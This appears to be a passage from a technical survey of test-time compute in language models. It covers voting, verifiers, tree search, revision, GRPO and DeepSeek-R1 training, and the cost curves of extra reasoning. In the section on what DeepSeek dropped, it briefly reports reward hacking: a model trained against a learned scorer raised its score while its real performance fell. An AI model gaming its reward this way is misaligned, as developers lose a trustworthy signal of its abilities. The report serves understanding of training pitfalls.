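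*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) introduced a method of this kind called PlanSearch. It has the model write various observations about a problem, builds different plans from them in plain words, and then asks for code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems chosen to avoid overlap with training data, the best single-attempt score of any model tested was 41.4%. Sampling 200 ordinary attempts raised the score to 60.6%, while 200 attempts through PlanSearch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 77.0%. The diversity of a model's ideas predicted how much it gained from search. The two higher figures are pass@200 scores, which count a problem as solved if any of the 200 attempts works, so achieving them in practice would require a way to pick out the working program.

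### Majority vote

The simplest way to choose an answer is by majority vote. This needs no verifier, but it does require checking whether answers match. Two correct essays won't match, and a poorly written program might count ½ and 0.5 as different answers and split the vote.

If the model's most probable answer is wrong, more samples make the vote less likely to be right. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 45%, and many other answers share the rest. A single sample is right 30% of the time, a vote among 25 samples about 19%, and a vote among 100 about 4%. A benchmark usually contains both problems like this and problems where the most probable answer is right, so the score can rise at first, as voting settles the easier problems, and then level off or fall.

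Brown and colleagues found a large gap between generating a right answer and selecting it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised pass@k from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also selected answers by majority vote, by a learned score, and by a vote weighted by that score. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. On many problems, fewer than one sample in a hundred was right, which is too few to affect a vote.

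Newer work has the model compare the arguments behind the answers. *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model first writes a pool of solutions. Separate "reviewer" runs then read the pool, find the steps where the solutions differ, work through those steps again and write a reconciled answer. The reviewers are prompted to consider whether a minority solution contains a correction that the others missed.

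The researchers tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, most of the model's 25 solutions were right. On 27 of them, most of its 25 reviews were right. In a second version, eight reviewers work in rounds until they all agree or reach a compute limit. This version scored 93.3% on the 2024 contest and 92.0% on the 2025 one, using about 36 model calls per problem instead of 50. The gains on MATH-500 and on a broad set of exam questions were only about one point each.

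Mixing in solutions from weaker models lowered GPT-OSS-120B's result on the 2024 AIME from 27 problems back to 25. The weaker models improved a great deal when they reviewed the mixed pool. Granite-4 was right in 0.1% of its own attempts and in 67.5% of its reviews of the pool. Since the pool also held solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, this suggests that a model can recognise a good argument that it could hardly ever have produced. But a method without an outside check can't correct a mistake that all the reviewers share.

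### Best-of-N and the verifier's mistakes

In best-of-N sampling, a verifier scores N complete solutions and the program returns the one with the highest score. The verifier is often an outcome reward model, a network trained on solutions labelled right or wrong to predict whether a new one is right. If the verifier is a test suite or a proof checker, it passes or fails each candidate, so the program can keep sampling until one passes.

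With a perfect verifier, this procedure's score is pass@k. A proof checker for a formal language such as Lean is close to perfect. If a verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the program needs more samples but usually still succeeds. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had solutions that were listed as correct but failed the problems' own tests, in some cases because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs.

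Passing wrong answers is more serious. Suppose that a verifier passes every correct answer and also passes a share f of the wrong ones. The share of passed answers that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

With p = 0.05 and f = 0.05, this is 0.05 / 0.0975, or about 51%. A program that returns the first answer to pass needs about ten attempts on average and is right about half the time, and a budget of a million attempts would not change that. With the same verifier, a model with p = 0.5 would be right about 95% of the time. The verifier's errors reduce accuracy more for weaker models because those models produce many more wrong answers for each right one.

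In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which programs worked. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For several models, the accuracy of the programs that passed was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could have closed the gap.

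They also showed that sampling can do harm before the budget runs out. In a simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% on a hard one, and the tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. Every failed attempt makes it more likely that the task is hard. With these values, their formulas give the following chances for each attempt, if all earlier ones have failed the tests:

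| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Passes and is correct | Passes but is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a right one, the third attempt loses more than it gains on average, so the search should stop after two. In the experiments, when the penalty was four times the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. If there is no penalty, this reason for stopping no longer applies, but the limit on accuracy remains.

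The limit also depends on how the program uses the verifier. In the example with 51%, the correct answers that pass might all agree while the wrong ones differ from each other, and then a vote among them would nearly always be right. A second verifier whose mistakes were independent of the first would raise 51% to about 95%. Neither remedy helps much if the wrong answers share a fault that the checks don't cover, as happens with test suites. On one task, Stroebl and colleagues found a program that wrongly turned decimal numbers into whole ones but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

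An ordinary outcome reward model scores each solution by itself. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built a verifier that also uses the other candidates. It takes the language model's internal vectors for all the sampled answers and the share of samples that agree with each answer, and estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. A solution's score can therefore rise or fall depending on the other candidates, and the verifier can learn how much weight to give agreement.

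On mathematics problems, using a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters, the new verifier improved accuracy by up to 6% over strong alternatives when choosing among 64 samples. It can also score provisional answers while the chains are still running, so the program can stop all of them once one score is high enough. Stopping early matched the best accuracy of the other verifiers in less than half the time. Better estimates of this kind lower f, but they can't bring it to zero if the model makes the same mistake in every sample.

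### Scoring steps instead of whole solutions

Best-of-N discards a whole solution if one step is wrong. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.74. All ten will be right about 5% of the time, so the program will need to generate about 20 full solutions, or 200 steps, to get one that works. With a perfect check after every step, the program could replace each bad step as it appeared and finish in about 14 steps.

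A process reward model is a network trained to provide such checks by scoring each intermediate step. Some training data comes from people who mark the steps by hand. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a scorer on a public set of such labels. The labels were for GPT-4's solutions, and the scorer worked badly on solutions from Google's PaLM 2. Even best-of-N turned up bad solutions that the scorer rated highly.

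They then switched to automatic labels. From each step of a solution, the base model writes several completions, and the share that ends in the right answer becomes the label for that step. If 12 of 16 completions succeed after step 3 but only 2 of 16 after step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. The label measures how likely this model is to succeed from that point, so a valid step towards a method that the model can't carry out will get a low score.

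The program also has to combine the step scores into one. For steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the minimum is 0.80, the average 0.88 and the product 0.68. The product penalises long solutions, because twenty steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36.

Beam search uses the step scores to guide the writing. A program that keeps four partial solutions might proceed as follows:

1. Sample four possible next steps for each of the four, which gives sixteen longer partial solutions.
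2. Score all sixteen with the process reward model.
3. Keep the best four and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until the solutions are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Beam search cannot return to a partial solution it has dropped, so it may lose the right approach if the first step looks unpromising. Independent sampling would let some attempts at that approach run to the end.

Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023) runs a similar search but uses the language model itself to evaluate the branches. The program prompts the model for several possible next steps, called "thoughts", and then to rate how promising each resulting position is. It uses these ratings to explore the tree and can return to an earlier branch. One example is the puzzle of making 24 from 2, 4, 7 and 9, using each number once. A possible first step is 7 − 4 = 3, which leaves 2, 3 and 9. Another is 9 × 7 = 63,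 which leaves 2, 4 and 63. If the model correctly rates the second set as impossible, the program drops that branch and continues from the first with 9 + 3 = 12 and 12 × 2 = 24.

The judge is a language model, so the limit on imperfect verifiers applies here too. Stroebl and colleagues list Tree of Thoughts among methods whose verifier can accept wrong work. The judge can also reject a good position early, which rules out every solution that builds on it.

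### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search spends its budget unevenly and lets a neglected branch back in. It comes from game-playing programs. Applied to text, each node of the tree is a partial solution, and each branch is a possible next step. The program repeats a cycle, called a rollout:

1. Starting at the question, follow the most attractive branch at each node until the end of the explored tree.
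2. Have the language model write one or more next steps there, and continue towards a complete solution.
3. Score the result with a process reward model.
4. Pass the score back up, updating the average value and the number of visits for every branch on the path.

A common rule for step 1 chooses the branch with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the branch's average score so far, P the probability the model gives to that step, N the number of visits to the node, n the number of visits to the branch, and c a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose c = 1 and a node has had nine visits. Branch A, with eight of those visits, Q = 0.70 and P = 0.7, comes to 0.93. Branch B, with one visit, Q = 0.50 and P = 0.3, comes to 0.95. The program tries B again despite its lower average, because one visit is too few to judge it by. If B keeps scoring badly, its bonus shrinks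 with each visit and the search returns to A.

Monte Carlo tree search is slow because each choice depends on the results of earlier rollouts. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that it generated fewer tokens than beam search and was slightly more accurate, but beam search can write all its candidates at the same time. Tree search can also run several rollouts at once, but until the first one finishes, every worker calculates the same values and goes to the same branch.

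Their remedy, adapted from older work on parallel search, is to count a rollout as a visit from the moment it starts. In the example, sending a worker to B raises N to 10 and B's count to 2. B's value falls to 0.82, A's becomes 0.95, and the next worker goes to A.

They also stop searches that are unlikely to produce an acceptable solution. If a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, adding steps can never raise it, so a search cannot succeed once every open branch has fallen below the acceptance threshold. That condition ended only about 5% of searches on MATH-500, so they loosened it to ignore branches that had scored badly at the first step. The system then gives the freed capacity to other searches. According to the paper, the slowest 1% of requests finished up to 2.83 times faster than with one-at-a-time search, without a loss of accuracy. A rule like this saves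 effort on problems that the scorer rates as hopeless, but these can include some that the model would have solved.

### Revision

A program can also give the model its own solution and ask for a better one. Whether this helps depends on the balance between mistakes repaired and right answers spoiled. Say that a fraction a of answers is right, and that one round of revision fixes a fraction r of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of the right ones. Accuracy afterwards is

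a·(1 − b) + (1 − a)·r

If a reviser corrects 10% of wrong answers (r = 0.10) and makes 5% of right answers wrong (b = 0.05), one round raises accuracy from 40% to 44% on hard problems but lowers it from 80% to 78% on easy ones. If the two rates stay the same, repeated rounds bring both accuracies towards r / (r + b), or 67%.

In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) compared revising solutions with sampling new ones at equal computation, using seven fairly small open models. Their method revises a solution until the model reproduces it exactly. Another round would then change nothing, because the model always takes its most probable token during revision, so the program starts a new solution. A majority vote over the final versions gives the answer.

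Nearly half of first revisions changed nothing, and revising improved the accuracy of individual solutions by only 0.5 to 2.4 points. At the largest budget, the method tied with a plain majority vote on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. Plain voting could use about six times as many votes for the same computation. On logic and spatial puzzles from LiveBench, revision made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, and plain voting scored up to 20.4 points higher.

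Sampling a new revision every round, without stopping when the solution settled, did much worse. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew. Adding a separate step in which the model criticised its solution before correcting it also lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 1.5 points.

Across models and benchmarks, the balance of repairs over breakages predicted well whether revising beat voting, with a correlation of 0.76. The two largest gains came mostly from formatting rather than reasoning. Before revision, only about 40% of the Gemma-4 model's solutions ended with an answer in the required box, and afterwards nearly all did. Revision can also be faster than voting because the program can check the unchanged part of a solution in parallel. On one set of problems, Bilal and colleagues' method took 78.5 seconds per question on a single processor, compared with 176.5 for voting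 at the same accuracy.

These results are for a model that rereads one finished solution with no new information. Wen and colleagues' reviewers do better, plausibly because they can focus on the places where solutions disagree. A failed test or an error message can also show a model where to look.

### Matching the method to the problem

Snell and colleagues asked how a program should divide a fixed amount of computation among these methods. They had PaLM 2 attempt each of 500 MATH problems 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them. For each level and amount of computation, they picked the strategy that worked best on half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

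The researchers had expected easy and hard problems to need different treatment. On an easy problem, the first attempt is usually on the right track and may need only a correction, so a series of revisions should work well. A harder problem may need an entirely different approach, which favours independent samples or a search guided by step scores. The results broadly supported this. Choosing the mix of revising and resampling by difficulty beat best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation, and choosing the kind of step-guided search by difficulty nearly did so at some budgets. No strategy helped much on the hardest problems. Search has nothing to select if p is close to zero and the scorer can't recognise a good start.

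The saving does not count the compute used to measure difficulty, which took those 2,048 attempts per problem. Snell and colleagues also tried measuring difficulty with a learned verifier's scores instead of the right answers, so that the method could run on new questions, but this still required the samples. They had also trained their models to revise answers and score steps, because prompting alone did not make the models of 2024 good at either.

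Later comparisons suggest that there is no general rule for choosing a search strategy. According to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), the best strategy depends on the language model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. The small model achieved that score with the help of a reward model, on problems with short, checkable answers. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested the well-known strategies under the same conditions on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, generating more than thirty billion tokens. No strategy was best in every case, and reasoning models differed in how the quality of a chain varied with its length and the problem's difficulty.

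## How does a model learn to search within its own reasoning?

The methods in the previous section rely on a program outside the model. In internal search, the model does part of that program's work as it writes. Most written solutions leave out the false starts, so pretraining offers few examples of search to imitate. Developers therefore have models generate their own chains of reasoning, then train the models on the chains that reach the right answer.

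### Learning from chains that worked

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, began with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters that could write chains of thought but often got the answer wrong. They turned its successes into training data with a simple loop:

1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt, and have the model write a chain and an answer for every question in a training set.
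2. Keep the chains that end in the right answer.
3. Train the original model on those chains.
4. Have the newly trained model attempt the questions again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

The loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because a failed question adds nothing to the training data. To get further, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer and asked for a chain of reasoning leading to it. For example, if the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct, the model only has to explain why a cart fits. The researchers then removed the hint and trained the model on the chain as if it had found the answer unaided.

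On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, this raised GPT-J's accuracy to 72.5%, which was 12.5 points higher than training the same model to answer directly and close to the 73.0% of a model thirty times larger. The method doesn't check the reasoning itself, and a random guess among the five options is right one time in five, so some of the chains in the training data probably reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

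### Including the mistakes

A model trained this way still mostly sees chains that go straight to the answer. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether a model learns more from records of a search, dead ends included. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, for example, a clean solution has three lines:

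- 74 + 24 = 98
- 36 + 44 = 80
- 98 − 80 = 18

The search record for the same puzzle is much longer. It lists five possible first moves, starting with 74 − 44 = 30. It next shows that after this move, 36 − 24 = 12 would leave 30 and 12. The search then tries the other four first moves without success, returns to 30 and 12, and subtracts to get 18.

Gandhi and colleagues produced 500,000 of these records with twelve simple search programs, which found a solution only 57% of the time. They trained one small transformer from scratch on the records and another on clean solutions to the same puzzles. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new puzzles. The model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%, even though that model had seen a correct solution to every training puzzle.

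The searching model had an advantage in this comparison beyond its training data. Its output counted as correct if a solution appeared anywhere in it, so it could try dozens of combinations, while the other model could try only one. Some of the gain therefore comes from having more attempts, as it does in external search. But here the model itself tracked the attempts, determined when to backtrack and did the arithmetic, without help from a separate program.

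The researchers then trained the searching model further on its own successes, using STaR and a reinforcement learning method. Each method raised accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the twelve search programs they learned from had solved, so they were not limited to what those programs could do. However, the programs were deliberately weak. A program that tried every way of combining the four numbers would solve every puzzle that has a solution.

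### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

STaR throws failed attempts away. RLVR learns from them too, by making the model less likely to repeat them. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same question, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. A program checks each final answer, for example by comparing it with a known result or running tests on code. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
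3. The training program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens in the better attempts and to lower it for those in the worse ones.
5. The updated model attempts new questions.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the version that DeepSeek used, step 3 gives attempt i an advantage of

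Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Success counts for more when it is rare:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
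|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, whether or not it helped, but training can still teach a particular habit, such as checking a result. Suppose that both correct attempts in the group of eight check their result by a second method, and so does one of the wrong ones. The advantages of these three attempts add up to about +2.9, so training makes such checks more likely. A phrase that occurs once in each of the eight attempts gets a total of zero. A useless phrase may appear in one group's successful attempts by luck, but over many groups these accidents tend to cancel out.

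When all the attempts at a question fail or all succeed, they have the same reward, so the group gives the model no signal about what to change. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method called DAPO therefore removes questions that the model always or never gets right. A question's usefulness depends on the model. With 16 attempts per question, a model that succeeds 20% of the time gets at least one correct attempt in 97% of groups. At a success rate of 1%, this falls to 15% of groups, and at 0.1% to fewer than 2%.

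GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one update. Let ρ be the probability of an attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each attempt, training maximises

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the first term stops growing once the attempt has become 20% more likely. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

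An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partly written chain. GRPO replaces this prediction with the group's average reward, which saves memory and computation. DeepSeek argues that the reward is especially hard to predict for long chains, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

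### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero experiment

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the clearest public test of this method. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The company skipped the usual stage of training on sample answers and went directly to RLVR, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of the publicly released R1 model.

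The prompt required the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but didn't specify how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to proper use of the tags. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

During training, the average accuracy of a single attempt on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote across attempts raised the trained model's score to 86.7%. The gains were largest on hard problems. On the most difficult of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, while on the three easiest levels it soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

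The responses grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Longer responses presumably became more common because they were right more often. DeepSeek also made room for them by doubling the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, after which both length and accuracy jumped.

The same recipe failed on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As their responses got longer, the models repeated themselves and showed no meaningful improvement on the AIME. DeepSeek attributes this to the models' limited capacity. A shortage of correct attempts to learn from may also have contributed.

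### Did self-correction emerge from training?

DeepSeek claims that reflection and self-checking emerged during reinforcement learning. Its best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero working on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After several lines of algebra, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts over.

DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Some of this increase may be due to longer responses, since the late surge came at about the time that DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

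Training strengthened a habit that the base model already had. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, on 500 MATH questions. Some of the base model's responses included "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but its responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

The base model could have picked up the habit from its training text, which included a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says the text also included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. These can't have been o1's chains of thought, because DeepSeek stopped collecting the text in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. DeepSeek also ran its training method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the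 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The method can therefore work without copying from earlier reasoning models.

A base model seems to gain more from reinforcement learning if it already tends to check its work and backtrack. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compares two models with 3 billion parameters each on Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already had these habits, improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B, which rarely did either. When the researchers first trained Llama on text chosen to contain such behaviour, it went on to improve about as much as Qwen. This is better evidence than word counts because the researchers changed the habit and saw the effect. It also fits how GRPO works, since GRPO can reinforce a behaviour only if it appears in some of the attempts. A later section covers the dispute over whether the result counts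 as a new ability.

The word "wait" is a poor measure of self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication in which the model learned to correct itself without such exclamations. Conversely, *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark built from picture puzzles, cites research suggesting that some apparent self-checks have no effect on the answer.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changes of approach in the middle of a chain are rare and generally harm accuracy. At every stage of training, chains that contained one were less likely to end in the right answer. But a model has more reason to change approach when an attempt is going badly, so these chains might have been wrong even more often without the change. The finding still counts against the idea that sudden insights explain most of what reasoning models gain from training.

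### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek collected several thousand of R1-Zero's successful chains, had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational style, and trained the base model on the rewritten chains. After this stage, the model scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, below R1-Zero's 77.9%. More reinforcement learning and a larger set of examples raised the score to 79.8% in the finished model.

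The rewriting also changed the model's voice. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 often writes "I", because DeepSeek found that users preferred it. The company warns that this style mainly reflects its own choices and can lead people to trust the model more than they should. R1's reasoning seems humanlike partly because of the rewriting.

### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek also tried the two forms of external search that seem most natural to build into training, process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search. It gives three reasons for dropping process reward models:

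- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- A model trained against a learned scorer finds ways to score well without reasoning well, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more computation.

DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it rewarded a model with a learned score for helpfulness. The score kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules instead of learned scorers to reward R1-Zero.

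DeepSeek tried tree search in the hope of repeating the success of AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by training on the results of its own searches. The possible continuations of a text multiply far faster than the possible moves in a board game, so DeepSeek capped the number of branches at each point. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also depended on a network that judged unfinished solutions, and DeepSeek could not train that network well enough for repeated rounds of search to keep improving the model.

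Both methods still helped when DeepSeek used them only while the model was answering. The company says its failures don't rule out either one for training. Those failures also came from a single laboratory, early in one project.

### Passing the skill to smaller models

A small model that learns little from its own attempts can instead learn from a stronger model's reasoning chains, a method called distillation. DeepSeek trained open Qwen and Llama models to reproduce, token by token, about 800,000 examples generated while building R1. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning problems with correct answers. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

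| Model | Training for reasoning | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No long chains | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1's examples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1's examples | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
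| DeepSeek-R1 | Full procedure | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Of the two 32-billion-parameter models, the one trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps did much worse than the one trained to copy R1. Copying supplies far more information than reinforcement learning, which gives one reward per attempt. The student gets a target for every token in its examples, which average about 5,400 tokens each and total some 4 billion.

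The smallest model beat GPT-4o on the mathematics contest but fell well short of it in science and programming. Its long chains of reasoning could not fully make up for a larger model's broader knowledge. Distillation also needs a teacher that already has the skill, and none of these students matched R1. DeepSeek concludes that exceeding the limits of human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

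### Training a model to spend more or less

R1 learned to vary the length of its chains without instruction to do so. On competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It used fewer than 100 for a sum such as 1 + 1, though DeepSeek had included examples of short answers to such sums in the training data.

A selectable effort level requires the model to connect an instruction with a length. A developer can do this by putting the level in the prompt during training and charging for tokens at a rate that depends on it. Gandhi and colleagues used a simpler version in one of their Countdown experiments, where the reward took account of both correctness and length. For effort levels, the reward might be

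reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (thousands of tokens)

with a large λ at low effort and a small one at high effort. Suppose that short chains of 1,000 tokens solve a type of problem 60% of the time, and long chains of 10,000 tokens solve it 80% of the time. At λ = 0.01, the average reward is 0.59 for short chains and 0.70 for long ones, so the model learns to write long chains. At λ = 0.05, the averages are 0.55 and 0.30, and it learns to write short ones. On an easy problem that both kinds of chain nearly always solve, short chains win at either rate. This would explain why a model at a high setting still answers simple questions briefly, although OpenAI's actual recipe for GPT-5.6 may be different.

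A length penalty also makes the rewards unequal when every attempt in a group fails, so the shortest failure gets a positive advantage. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, even tiny differences in length produce advantages of the usual size. The model could therefore learn to stop reasoning early on the problems that most need long reasoning. Applying the penalty only to correct attempts avoids this.

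### Reasoning past one context window

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the prompt, the chain and the answer all have to fit in it. Gandhi and colleagues kept to four numbers in Countdown because their model's window held 4,096 tokens, and a search with five numbers can run to 60,000.

Systems that work for hours get around the limit with summaries. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary of its progress, and the program starts a new window that contains only the original task and the summary. With a window of 200,000 tokens and summaries of 5,000, ten windows would allow almost 2 million tokens of reasoning.

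How much a summary loses depends on the problem. When tracking five objects through a series of swaps, the model needs only their current arrangement, so a one-line summary loses nothing. A search for a proof is harder to compress, because the summary has to record which approaches failed and why. The model may retry an approach that the summary omits, and if the summary lists a false result as proved, the model can no longer look back at the working to find the mistake. Reinforcement learning can in principle train the summaries too, since the reward for the final answer can also be applied to their tokens.

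A model can also extend its reasoning by dividing it among subagents, which are separate runs of the model with their own context windows. A lead run gives each subagent part of the task and reads only the subagents' reports. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 Sol uses four subagents at about the same effort level as the Max setting. He expected Ultra to score about the same as Max but finish sooner.

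Unlike the runs in majority voting, subagents each do a different part of the work. For a list of 6,000 swaps, each of four subagents could combine 1,500 swaps into a single rearrangement, and the lead run would then apply the four rearrangements in order. Following a long trail of pointers through a table is harder to divide, because the second subagent can't start until the first has reached the end of its part.

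## How much does extra thinking buy, and what does it cost?

Longer chains of reasoning and larger samples of answers usually raise a model's score, but each equal gain tends to require multiplying the computation by the same factor. Developers plot this relationship with computation on a logarithmic axis, which makes progress look steady even though the computation required grows exponentially.

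### How to read the charts

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 included two charts of accuracy on the AIME. One plotted accuracy against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other against test-time compute, the computation used to answer. In both, the points lay close to a rising straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that each axis spans a factor of about 100. Over that range, extra test-time compute raised accuracy from around 20% to around 80%.

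On a logarithmic axis, steps of equal length multiply the computation by equal factors. A straight line therefore means

score = a + b · log₁₀(C)

where C is the computation per question and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Gaining Δ points takes 10^(Δ/b) times as much computation. If b is 10, going from 50% to 80% takes 10³, or 1,000 times as much:

| Score | Computation | Cost per question, if a score of 50% costs $0.10 |
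|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $0.10 |
| 60% | 10 | $1 |
| 70% | 100 | $10 |
| 80% | 1,000 | $100 |

The last 10 points account for $90 of the $100. On o1's chart, b was about 30, so the same improvement would have taken only ten times the computation. The line can't stay straight forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and over a wide enough range the curve is S-shaped.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares o1's chart with Brown and colleagues' results from repeated sampling. Those curves also look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, although the extra computation went only to more attempts. A straight line is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its time better than it would by trying repeatedly. Ord guessed that o1 did, but could not confirm it from the chart.

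A better model might shift the curve to the left, reducing the computation needed for every score by the same factor. It might also make the curve steeper or raise the level at which it flattens, and Ord considers either of these more impressive. Telling these changes apart requires scores from both models over overlapping ranges of computation, which OpenAI's early results for o3 lacked. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much computation as the cheapest version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for about $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the improvement came from a better model.

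### Curves from 2026

*More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports scores at many token budgets instead of one. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On mathematics and academic questions, budgets of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. About 8% of the institute's shorter cybersecurity tasks required budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

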